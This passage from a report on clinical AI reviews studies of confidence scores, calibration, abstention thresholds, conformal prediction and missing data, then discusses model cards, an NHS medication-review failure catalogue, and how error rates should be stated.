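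Results for newer models are more mixed. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases and collected 20 answers to each. They also tested a combined score, which multiplies an option's share of the answers by the average confidence stated for it. If 12 of 20 answers are option A, with an average confidence of 80%, option A scores 48. The table shows how often each model's first answer was right and the AUC of each score. Agreement means entropy calculated from the chosen options.

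| Model | First answer right | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, agreement was far more informative than stated confidence, which was close to guesswork. For Claude, asking once did as well as asking 20 times. The study had only 94 cases, too few to establish which method is best (the 95% interval for GPT-5's combined score runs from 0.67 to 0.87). The results do suggest that hospitals should not assume a method that works with one model will work with another.

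In larger tests on other models, methods that compare repeated answers did better. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared methods across ten open-weight models and 1,810 questions from eleven clinical specialties, and semantic entropy did best overall. Outside medicine, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.52 to 0.57 for methods in which the model rates itself, and about 0.74 to 0.75 for methods that compare several answers. Answering questions about tables is at least closer to searching a record than answering examination questions is. Comparing answers requires running the model several times for each question, typically between 4 and 20.

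A score can separate right answers from wrong ones and still be badly calibrated. In Testoni and Calixto's tests, the small model Llama-3.2-3B had the highest AUC with semantic entropy but was among the worst calibrated. A more accurate model is not always better calibrated either. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' stated confidence with their share of right answers on 2,000 medical examination questions each. Gemini 2.5 was right more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (90.4% against 88.6%), but its calibration error was larger (0.094 against 0.060). GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 91.1%, and an error of 0.063. GPT-4o had the largest error, 0.127.

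Average calibration error also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Part of each figure is due to chance, because with 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time would show an error of at least about 0.02. Boie and colleagues equate an error of 0.10 with at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten decisions, but this doesn't follow, because calibration error also includes underconfidence. For example, a model that always states 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time has an error of 0.10.

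Studies that seem to contradict each other may be measuring different properties. Tian and colleagues, cited in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026), found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability in chat models such as GPT-4. Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probability was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A hospital that wants to filter out wrong answers should compare methods on separation first, since calibration is easier to repair afterwards.

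All the medical tests used examination questions or teaching cases, which usually contain the facts needed to answer them, whereas patient records often don't. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite clear medical questions to be vague, incomplete or mildly contradictory, and every model they tested became less accurate. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise vague questions from the numbers inside a language model before it answers. The probe's AUC was on average 49% higher than existing uncertainty methods achieved. Because an AUC can't exceed 1, the existing methods are unlikely to have averaged more than about 0.67 at detecting vague questions.

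### Answering only above a threshold

Making a system abstain below a confidence threshold is called selective prediction. Wienholt and colleagues tested this with 706 questions about medical images, rejecting any question with an entropy above 0.3. GPT-4o was right on 51.7% of all the questions and on 76.3% of the 334 that it still answered. In absolute numbers, wrong answers fell from 341 to 79, and the system also withheld about 110 right ones. GPT-4.1 improved from 54.8% to about 68% on 499 questions. (The abstract gives 63.8%, but the results for the two sets of images add up to 68.3%.)

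Much of this gain came from avoiding difficult questions. Many of the questions were only about the type of scan, the organ shown or the direction of view, which a radiologist wouldn't need to ask. GPT-4o still answered most of these, but it answered only 11 of the 125 questions about abnormalities and got 4 right. On a separate set of 206 clinical images that required a diagnosis, it answered 29 and got 14 right.

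A fair comparison between systems therefore has to take into account how many questions they answer. Song, Jeong and Sung (2025), in *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation*, propose a measure that does this, and test it on TrustEHRAgent, their agent for answering questions from patient records. The measure is the highest accuracy an agent can reach while keeping hallucinations, by which they mean any wrong answers, below a cap:

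accuracy under a cap = the highest value, over all thresholds, of (right answers given / all questions), provided that (wrong answers given / answers given) ≤ cap

TrustEHRAgent rates its confidence from 0 to 10 at each step of a search. At the end, a language model reads the question, the steps and the answer, and rates the answer from 0 to 4. The software averages the five possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, and divides by 4. If the probabilities are 60% for a 4, 30% for a 3 and 10% for a 2, the confidence is (2.4 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 4, or about 0.88. In one example, a user asked what "ac embl internl jug vein" stands for. The agent's searches found no match, its confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.60 to 0.40 over successive steps, and it abstained with a final score of 0.499. The right answer was a clot in the internal jugular veins.

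Song and colleagues used 580 questions about MIMIC-III and 580 about eICU, another intensive care database. The table shows the percentage of all questions that the agent answered correctly under each cap.

| Wrong answers allowed, as a share of answers given | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 62.1 | 59.8 |
| At most 50% | 62.1 | 59.8 |
| At most 30% | 44.2 | 25.3 |
| At most 10% | 3.3 | 2.2 |

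Capping the share of answers that can be wrong at 50% makes no difference to TrustEHRAgent, because it is already wrong less often than that. With a 30% cap on MIMIC-III, it answers 44 of every 100 questions correctly and up to 19 incorrectly, and abstains on at least 37. Two simpler agents with the same confidence method scored zero under this cap because no confidence threshold brought their error rates down to 30%. If a hospital set the cap at 10%, which is still a high error rate for questions about medicines, TrustEHRAgent would answer only about 19 of 580 questions correctly and abstain on nearly all the rest.

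Even these figures are probably optimistic for the agent as tested, because the formula picks the best threshold after the results are known. A hospital has to fix the threshold in advance, so the error rate on new questions may exceed the cap. However, the agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older model, and a newer one would probably do better. The scoring may also have understated the agent's performance, because it accepted only answers that matched the reference exactly.

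### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a list of possible answers, which is longer when the system is less certain. It sets its threshold on separate cases and comes with a guarantee. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a model that assigns probabilities to diagnoses.

1. Set aside some patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use to train the model. Suppose there are 99 of these calibration cases.
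2. Give each case a score equal to one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly on that patient.
3. Choose the acceptable error rate, here 10%. Add one to the number of cases, multiply by 90% and round up if necessary. This gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

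If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A breathless patient might have probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 10% for pulmonary embolism and 5% for asthma. Her list would be pneumonia and heart failure.

The list is guaranteed to contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when combined with theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case her true diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists.

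The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common diseases and 100 have rare ones. If the list is right for 95% of the first group and 45% of the second, it is right for 900 patients overall, and the guarantee holds. The guarantee also counts all errors equally, so the list for the breathless patient can leave out pulmonary embolism, which may be the most urgent possibility. Finally, the 90% is an average over the possible sets of calibration cases. A threshold set from one sample of 99 cases will usually have a true rate between about 84% and 95%.

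A hospital can calibrate each group separately, but this takes more data. With a 10% error target, a group needs at least nine cases, because with eight cases the rule calls for the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. A 1% target requires at least 99 cases, which are hard to collect for a rare disease.

The guarantee fails under dataset shift because a new patient's score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. If a hospital starts to admit sicker patients on whom the model does worse, 25% of them might have scores above the old threshold. The lists would then include the correct diagnosis for only 75% of these patients, while the software would still report 90% coverage. To detect the problem, the hospital would have to compare the lists with later diagnoses. It could then recalibrate on recent patients.

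The method also works with language models. Testoni and Calixto drew 20 answers to each question and built the lists from how often each option appeared, again with a target of 90%. But the calibration cases have to resemble the questions clinicians will ask, and examination questions may not.

### How a missing test affects the result

Missing data can make a well-calibrated probability misleading. Suppose a patient has no lactate result. Among comparable patients, 40% have a high lactate. The model would put her risk of sepsis at 30% if her lactate were high and at 5% if it were normal. Without the result, the best estimate is the weighted average:

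0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

Among 1,000 such patients, 150 will develop sepsis, so the 15% figure is right on average. But the risk is 30% for the 400 with a high lactate and 5% for the 600 with a normal one. If the hospital starts treatment at a risk of 20%, following the model would mean treating none of them, including the 400 at higher risk. Lowering the threshold to 10% would mean treating all of them, including the 600 at lower risk. The doctor would learn more if the display gave the risk for each lactate result.

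Software that fills in a missing value with the most likely one does worse. It would assume a normal lactate and report a 5% risk for everyone, which predicts 50 cases of sepsis instead of 150.

The example also shows how much uncertainty the test would remove. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the variance is the risk multiplied by one minus the risk. Before the test, this is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. After it, the variance is 0.30 × 0.70 for patients with a high result and 0.05 × 0.95 for the others, which averages 0.1125. The test therefore removes about 12% of the variance, and the rest would remain even with a perfect lactate measurement. The test may still be worth doing, because the result can move the patient across the treatment threshold.

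The 40% is the weak point of the calculation. It comes from tested patients, and because doctors order lactate selectively, it is probably too high for untested ones. Given a reasonable estimate of the probabilities, the same method works for a value that is present but doubtful. For an oximeter reading of 95%, software could run the model with several plausible true oxygen levels, weight the results by how likely each level is, and show the range.

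### Asking for the missing input

CURE-AI is a proposal for turning uncertainty into a specific request. Under its first rule, if epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold and inputs are missing, the system requests those inputs by name. In an invented example, a 65-year-old patient with diabetes and kidney disease arrives at hospital mildly confused. The model estimates a high probability of hyperglycemia, but the patient's glucose monitor has not sent its data and a blood panel is missing. The system withholds its recommendation and prompts the clinician to connect the monitor and order the panel.

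The system also advises against more tests if the data is complete and the remaining uncertainty is biological. It leaves the decision to a person if the possible harm is large, flags conflicts with hospital protocols, and recommends repeat measurements when the history is too short to judge a trend. The same 20% uncertainty could therefore lead to a blood test for one patient and no further tests for another.

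Nobody has shown that this works. Zikos and colleagues say they have no empirical validation, only one hypothetical patient, and that their equations describe relationships and cannot be used to calculate a value. They leave each hospital to set the thresholds. They propose simulating the rules on past records first, then studying clinicians who use them. They say they would have to revise the idea if it failed to reduce unnecessary tests or protocol violations.

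The rules also depend on software that can distinguish reducible from irreducible uncertainty, which most current systems don't attempt. The first rule doesn't rank the many blank fields in most records, but the lactate calculation can be used to rank them. If the risk would stay at 15% whatever a missing cholesterol result showed, the system doesn't need to request it, whereas a lactate result could change the treatment. The rule against further tests may discourage a useful one, because a record can contain every input the model uses and still lack a test that the model never uses.

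Some evidence supports the more general idea of asking before answering. Liu and colleagues used their probe to decide when a system should ask the user for clarification, and report that this improved accuracy by 9.48% on average across four open-weight models. However, the vague questions in their tests were artificial, and using the probe requires access to the model's internals, which commercial developers generally don't provide. Asking for missing information also wouldn't help when the information is present but wrong, as with the swapped blood tube in the first section.

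## What should clinicians be told about how a system fails?

A system can be confident and consistent but still wrong, and doctors can't detect such an error from its confidence score. They can prepare for this kind of failure only if someone has told them what triggers it and what to check. Existing templates for this kind of disclosure describe how developers built and tested a system more than how it fails.

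### From model cards to "Model Facts"

Researchers at Google introduced model cards in 2019. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) describes a model card as a one- or two-page record of a model's training data, intended uses and performance. The cards encourage developers to report in a standard form but give clinicians no guidance on using a model with patients. In 2020 Sendak and colleagues designed a label called "Model Facts" to tell clinicians "how, when, how not, and when not" to use a model's output. The label borrows from the fact boxes that explain a drug's benefits and risks.

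Knowing when not to use a model can matter as much as knowing its accuracy. The INFLUENCE tool estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. Mingels reports that Zhao and colleagues applied it to decisions about primary treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. The software worked as designed, but it was used for patients it was not designed for.

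### What the main templates cover

Four more recent templates go further than the early cards:

- The Coalition for Health AI, or CHAI (2024), drafted an Applied Model Card with a working group that included people from Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Oracle.
- A US certification rule called HTI-1 has required developers of record software to make "source attributes" available to users. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Analysis* (2023), from a health technology association, lists them.
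- FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends plain-language content for software that the agency does not regulate as a medical device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript.
- Article 13 of the EU AI Act sets out the instructions for use that come with a high-risk AI system.

| Subject | CHAI card | US source attributes | FDA guidance | EU Article 13 |
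|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use, users, patients, workflow, human oversight | Intended use and type of output | Use, users and patients | Intended purpose, human oversight |
| Uses to avoid | Cautioned settings and uses | Out-of-scope uses | No separate item | Foreseeable misuse that creates risks |
| Input data | Source and type | Use of demographic, social and health-status data | Required inputs, how to obtain them, quality requirements | Specifications, where appropriate |
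| Development data | Who was included and excluded, demographics | Training and test data | Enough detail to compare with one's own patients | Relevant information, where appropriate |
| Performance | Usefulness, fairness and safety, with the type of test | Validity and fairness, including outside and local data if available | Study results, including groups with untested or variable performance | Expected accuracy, what affects it, results for particular groups |
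| Known risks | An open field | Part of out-of-scope use | No separate item | Known or foreseeable circumstances that create risks |
| Problems in this patient's data | No field | No field | Missing, corrupted or unexpected values, shown with the output | No field |
| Upkeep | Version, monitoring, updates | Revision date, validation schedule | No separate item | Maintenance, planned changes, logs |

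The templates also differ in who receives the information. Article 13 is written for deployers, such as hospitals, and a doctor on the ward may never see the instructions. According to HIMSS, the US rule requires that users be able to open a plain-language description from within the record software. If an outside company made the tool, the software need only indicate which items are unavailable.

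The FDA guidance is the only one of the four that covers information about the individual patient. A doctor who sees "lactate missing" beside a sepsis score learns something that a card written months earlier could not include. The agency excludes software for urgent decisions from this category because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

Known risks get the least structure. In CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024), "Known risks and limitations" is a heading followed by a blank space. CHAI's draft instructions don't cover this heading, although they request "all known risks" under two neighbouring ones. Article 13 comes closest to requiring developers to state what triggers a failure, because it mentions "circumstances" that may create risks. But a developer could complete any of the four without saying how often a particular failure happens,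 what it looks like on the screen or how to catch it.

### Failures in NHS medication reviews

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, published in December 2025, catalogues real failures and shows how much an open field can leave out. The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model released that August, on records from general practices in Cheshire and Merseyside. The model received each patient's coded history, without doctors' free-text notes, and had to identify medication problems and propose a response. It could not consult a drug reference or request more information.

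The researchers selected 300 patients from a test set of 200,000. A hundred had at least one known prescribing hazard, such as methotrexate without folic acid. Another hundred had none of these hazards but were similarly complex. For the last hundred, also without the hazards, the researchers chose 50 patients the model had flagged and 50 it had not. They excluded 23 patients, mainly for poor data, and an experienced clinician reviewed the model's output for the other 277.

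The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem that required action, and 12 of the other 71. A model card could truthfully report a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83%. Yet the model's output was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (47%), because it often named wrong problems, missed real ones or proposed the wrong response.

The researchers sorted the 178 failures by underlying reason.

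| Reason | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was lacking | 51 | Advised stopping the heart drug verapamil at once, without finding out why the patient took it |
| Guidelines applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Advised a frail 80-year-old to restart every heart medicine she had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding of how care works in practice | 30 | Treated two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate, although no single tablet provides the intended 3.75 mg |
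| Factual error | 25 | Claimed that Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, contained clopidogrel |
| Unsafe route to a sensible goal | 23 | Advised stopping a contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative |

Failures to account for context outnumbered factual errors 153 to 25, or about six to one. The researchers conclude that giving models more medical knowledge will not fix most of the problems.

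The ratio depends partly on how the test was set up and how the failures were classified. The model's instructions required specific actions and ruled out "refer to specialist" as a sufficient answer. The researchers accept that this may have encouraged overconfidence. Some of the missing context, such as a patient's goals for care, was not in the coded data. Nine of the "overconfidence" failures were missed hazards, such as absent folic acid, that could equally reflect a lack of knowledge. Reclassifying those nine as knowledge failures would lower the ratio to about four to one.

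The model's errors about duplicate prescriptions are harder to excuse. Its instructions included the fact that doctors often combine tablets to reach a dose, yet it repeatedly mistook such combinations for duplicates. A developer who has added an instruction to prevent a known failure should therefore test whether the failure has stopped before removing that failure from the disclosure.

Most of the failures would have done little or no harm, even if someone had followed the advice without checking it. The harm would have been nil in 48%, mild in 44% and moderate in 7.5%, and one failure, the verapamil advice, might have caused severe harm. The researchers describe these as percentages of the 178 failures, but they match a total of 147, the number of patients without a fully correct output, not 178. None of the figures describes ordinary practice, because the sample over-represented complex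 patients. The single reviewer saw the model's answers before judging them, which probably made the model look better than it was.

### A fuller failure entry

The developer of this system could write, under known limitations, "The model misidentifies some UK brands, including Monomil XL and Zapain, so look up the ingredients." A pharmacist could do much more with that than with "Output may be inaccurate if records are incomplete." The second warning is true, but almost every record is incomplete, so a doctor would have to distrust everything or ignore the warning. "The model may hallucinate" is no more useful.

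One case from the NHS study shows what a complete entry might contain. A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had high blood sugar and no insulin on her general practice (GP) record. The model recommended starting insulin urgently to prevent ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. But people with type 1 diabetes cannot live without insulin, so she must already have been taking it. The reviewer concluded that a hospital service supplied the insulin, probably for a pump, and that her GP record omitted it.

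| Field | What it states | Entry for this failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The conditions that set it off | A hospital supplies a medicine that the GP record does not list |
| What the clinician sees | The output on the screen | An urgent recommendation to start insulin |
| Frequency | A count and its denominator | At least 1 of 277 reviewed patients, in a sample weighted towards complex cases; rate in ordinary use unknown |
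| Severity | Likely harm if someone acts without checking | Dangerously low blood sugar if she takes the new insulin on top of her own |
| Affected patients | Who is at risk | People with type 1 diabetes who get insulin from a hospital; others with hospital-supplied medicines |
| Silent? | Whether anything signals the failure | Yes; the advice looks the same as it would for a patient who really lacked insulin |
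| What to check | The quickest way to catch it | Ask the patient where she gets her insulin, and contact her diabetes team |
| Date and version | What was tested, and when | gpt-oss-120b on coded GP records; reviewed October to November 2025 |

The frequency is the weakest part of this entry. The researchers report 11 failures in this failure's broader group, where the model misread prescription records or care pathways, but they give no separate rate for missing hospital medicines. A doctor would learn more from the rate among patients with type 1 diabetes and no insulin on their GP record. That rate could be close to 100%, even if the failure is rare among all patients.

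The severity is also debatable. The reviewer rated only the verapamil advice as potentially severe, so this case must have received a lower grade. That seems lenient for a recommendation that could double a patient's insulin. Such grades are matters of judgement, so the entry should record who made them and on what assumptions.

The date and version matter because an entry may not be true of the next model. A newer model can even do worse, as one did in the health-coaching test by Pugh and colleagues.

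### What agents need in addition

The NHS system read one fixed file per patient and returned one answer. An agent with access to the hospital's insulin records might have searched for them. An agent's failures depend on its model, tools and permissions, so the disclosure has to cover all three.

- **Which data it can read, and how old the data is.** The disclosure should name the sources the agent cannot reach, such as hospital prescriptions or scanned letters, and say when each of the others was last updated. It should also describe the limits of the search. If searches match only complete diagnosis codes, as they apparently did in the adrenal case, a doctor who knows this will not rely on "no thyroid disease found".
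- **What it does when a tool fails.** Users need to know how often the agent retries, whether it tells them, and whether it can mistake part of a long result for the whole. For orders, they need to know what happens after a timeout, since a simple retry can duplicate an order that has already gone through, as in the tests by Zhan and colleagues.
- **When it abstains.** An empty answer can mean that the agent searched and found nothing, that the search broke down, or that a rule forbids an answer. A doctor should be able to tell these apart. The disclosure should also give the rate of needless refusals alongside the rate of unsupported answers.
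- **What it may write.** This should be a list of actions, such as drafting a note, messaging a patient or placing an order, with the person who has to approve each one. Notes belong on the list because other software may later read them as fact.
- **How to undo it.** Cancelling an order does not help a patient who has already taken the drug, and correcting a note does not correct the copies. The disclosure should say who can reverse each action, how quickly they must do it, and where to find the log of everything the agent changed.

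The four templates cover parts of this. CHAI's instructions include a description of how the model interacts with record systems, and Article 13 covers logs and human oversight. None of the four has a specific field for listing which parts of a record the software may change.

A useful entry for an imaginary prescribing agent could be short: "The agent reads this hospital's orders live, but it sees outside medication lists only as of the last visit. It drafts prescriptions but cannot send them. After a timeout, it checks once for the draft and then alerts you. You can delete unwanted drafts from the orders tab." A doctor could read that in 15 seconds and know that a recent change by another clinic might be missing.

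### What clinicians ask for

Mingels interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. Each looked at three descriptions of the same model: a Model Card, a Model Facts label and a form based on TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for research papers.

The clinicians were mainly concerned with whether a model suited the patient in front of them. They wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developers had left out. One asked whether a model trained on patients with one stage of cancer spread would still work for patients at the next stage. They also found the AUC hard to use, because a model with a good AUC can still miss too many cases or raise too many false alarms for a particular decision. Several preferred sensitivity, specificity and counts of false results.

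Both groups wanted explicit warnings about when not to use a model. The AI experts said that developers often fill in the limitations section too vaguely, and that those without clinical training struggle to judge which limitations are critical. This is a practical reason for clinicians and developers to write failure entries together, since the insulin error would look like sensible advice to most programmers.

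Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least, but thought none of the three was sufficient. The sample was small, all the clinicians worked in specialist centres, and everyone saw the formats in the same order, so the ranking is only suggestive.

In a Belgian study, *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians, who wanted to assess AI by its error rates, false positives, negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) and reproducibility. A radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." The physicians thought AI would be most valuable in ambiguous cases, but they also trusted it least there. A separate result for ambiguous scans would help them with these cases much more than an overall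 accuracy figure would.

Their request for reproducibility is well founded. In the NHS study, the researchers ran the system ten times on each patient. When it initially flagged a patient, it did so again 96% of the time, but when it initially found nothing that required action, it repeated that result only 63% of the time. A doctor who sees a single result with no flag cannot know how reproducible it is unless someone tells her.

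Clinicians' requests are still an incomplete guide to what a disclosure should contain. The woman with diabetes was the kind of adult NHS patient the system was meant for, so a perfect description of the intended population would not have warned her doctor. Doctors also can't ask about failures they haven't thought of, such as the omissions that the clinicians interviewed by Roberts and colleagues had overlooked.

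### If nobody reads it

One objection to fuller entries is that busy clinicians won't read them. The clinicians in Mingels's study expected colleagues to skip or forget disclaimers, doubted that anyone would follow up references, and pointed out that many doctors have no time to read about a model. If each of the 45 case descriptions in the NHS study became an entry as long as the one for insulin, the list would run to several thousand words.

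Participants suggested a summary visible at a glance, with more detail on demand, inside the software clinicians already use. FDA's guidance similarly recommends putting the most decision-relevant information first to avoid overload. For the insulin failure, the summary could read, "Type 1 diabetes, but no insulin on this record. A hospital may supply it. Ask before prescribing." The full entry would be one click away, and the complete list of failures would go mainly to the pharmacists and safety staff who choose and monitor the system.

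The detailed entry makes the short message possible because software can check for a diabetes code without an insulin prescription and show the message only for those patients. A warning like "records may be incomplete" doesn't specify anything to check, so the software can only show it to everyone. Developers have to do more work to write a precise trigger, but doctors then have less to read.

Even well-targeted messages have drawbacks. The Dutch clinicians disagreed about pop-ups, and some worried that people would tire of them or click past them. Some of the AI experts preferred to block predictions outside a model's intended scope. One clinician objected that age limits, for example, are a poor guide to individual patients, since some 72-year-olds are fitter than people in their sixties. Blocking seems reasonable when the output would be meaningless, for example when a required measurement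 is missing, but a borderline age should trigger a warning that the doctor can overrule.

Layers also don't help when the software can't detect the trigger for a message. If a hospital supplies a drug and the GP record contains no sign of it, no message will appear. Such failures belong on the summary page and in training, most harmful first, because the doctor has to remember them without a prompt.

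Someone has to keep the information current, whatever its format. CHAI recommends that developers issue a new card when they discover a new risk, change the intended use or make a structural change such as replacing the underlying model, and that users ask for an updated card every year. Because a year is a long time to wait for news of a dangerous failure, hospitals could ask developers to send a new entry whenever they find a failure, and could add the short warning to the software the same day.

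## How should a failure rate be stated?

A doctor can't tell from a single percentage, such as "90% accurate", how many alerts will be false or how many sick patients the system will miss, because both depend on how common the illness is among her patients.

### The same model in two places

Suppose a sepsis model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, as in the earlier examples. One hospital runs it on a general ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, and another runs it in an intensive care unit where 20% do. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in each setting.

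| | Ward (2% have sepsis) | Intensive care (20% have sepsis) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 20 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 16 | 160 |
| Missed cases | 4 | 40 |
| False alerts | 98 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 14% | 67% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 90% | 88% |

The last row shows what people usually mean by accuracy. This figure is slightly higher on the ward, even though six out of seven alerts there are false. Software that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate on the ward and would miss every case.

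An alert is more likely to be correct in intensive care than on the ward, but a patient without an alert is also more likely to have sepsis (about 5%, compared with 0.5% on the ward). A developer should therefore give the numbers of correct alerts, false alerts and missed cases for a stated share of patients with sepsis, so that a hospital can redo the calculation with its own share. This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which may not be true if one hospital's patients are much sicker than another's.

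### Errors per sentence, per note or per day

At a rate of one serious error per 1,000 notes, a clinician who writes 20 notes a day would meet one every 50 working days on average. A hospital with 500 such clinicians produces 10,000 notes a day and would average ten serious errors daily. The clinician can use the first figure to decide how carefully to read, and the hospital can use the second to decide how many people it needs to catch and correct errors.

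The unit can also change how common a failure seems. Fox and colleagues confirmed 618 scribe errors, or 1.09 per note, which might lead a reader to expect an error in nearly every note. But only 31.3% of notes had any, because the errors cluster, with up to 18 findings in a single note. Their software also sometimes found the same error more than once. One method of grouping duplicates gives about 265 distinct errors, or 0.47 per note.

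*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches the per-sentence rate in the company study mentioned earlier, so part of this range probably comes from differences in the unit used. The company study also found omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences, but its hallucination rate is a percentage of note sentences, so adding the two would be meaningless.

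### When a test finds no errors

Suppose a hospital checks 300 notes and finds no serious errors. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the result therefore rules out rates above about 1% but not lower ones. The general version is called the rule of three:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / number of cases checked

The rule of three works because the chance of finding no errors in n cases with error rate p is roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. For the hospital with 10,000 notes a day, finding no serious errors in a check of 300 notes is compatible with up to 100 serious errors a day.

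Drug safety researchers use the same rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. To show that a scribe makes fewer than one serious error per 1,000 notes, someone would have to check about 3,000 notes and find no serious errors. Pieces Technologies claimed fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 of its clinical summaries. Showing that would take about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations.

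The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that reviewers recognise every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before trusting a count of zero. If reviewers notice only half the serious errors, the limit for 300 clean notes doubles to about 2%.

### Who counted the errors, and in which notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at UC Davis Health in California. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. In 19 of the rated drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

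For 19 cases out of 356, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 8%, which accounts only for chance. Other sources of error are harder to quantify. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, so the sample may not be representative. They also judged notes of their own visits, typically about four hours later, and may have forgotten some of what the scribe left out.

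Independent reviewers would solve only part of this problem, because clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) includes a pilot in which several clinicians judged the same decisions by AI systems. The pilot measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.28 for whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 for whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 for whether it was unacceptable.

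Error rates also vary between automated reviewers. When Fox and colleagues gave two language models the same strict instructions, one flagged errors in 27.8% of a sample of notes and the other in 54.8%. Rates also varied with the type of consultation. Across the full study, 43.4% of notes from recorded British consultations had a confirmed error, compared with 13.5% to 18.3% of notes from consultations that the researchers had written. A developer who tests only on scripted consultations could therefore report a misleadingly low error rate without hiding any results.

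### Whether the count includes omissions

Many developers use a language model to check another model's notes, and such checks can miss most omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of notes that differed by one error, either a removed fact or an added or altered one. They measured how often a language-model judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the good one, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones.

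The likely reason is that a missing fact leaves no text for the judge to check. Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of good notes. A low error rate from an automated check is therefore weak evidence that a scribe leaves little out.

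Studies that count omissions can also seem to disagree more than they do. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in earlier audits of AI notes, but 23% in the study of three scribes. That share depends on how many other errors the reviewers counted. The share of notes with an omission differed much less between studies, at 15.4% in the three-scribe study and 18% at UC Davis.

### How serious the errors are

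An error rate that counts spelling mistakes and missed allergies equally is of little use, so developers need to grade errors by the harm they could cause. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) graded errors this way in AI advice on 100 real requests from doctors to specialists and 1,000 variants of them. For each request, board-certified physicians rated a list of possible actions, such as ordering a urine test. Their scale combined how appropriate the action was with the World Health Organization's definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm. They rated the harm of leaving out a good action as well as of taking a bad one.

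Following the advice exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The researchers also calculated that doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. This baseline helps to interpret the other figures, because it shows that even the system with the 24.6% rate was safer than no action.

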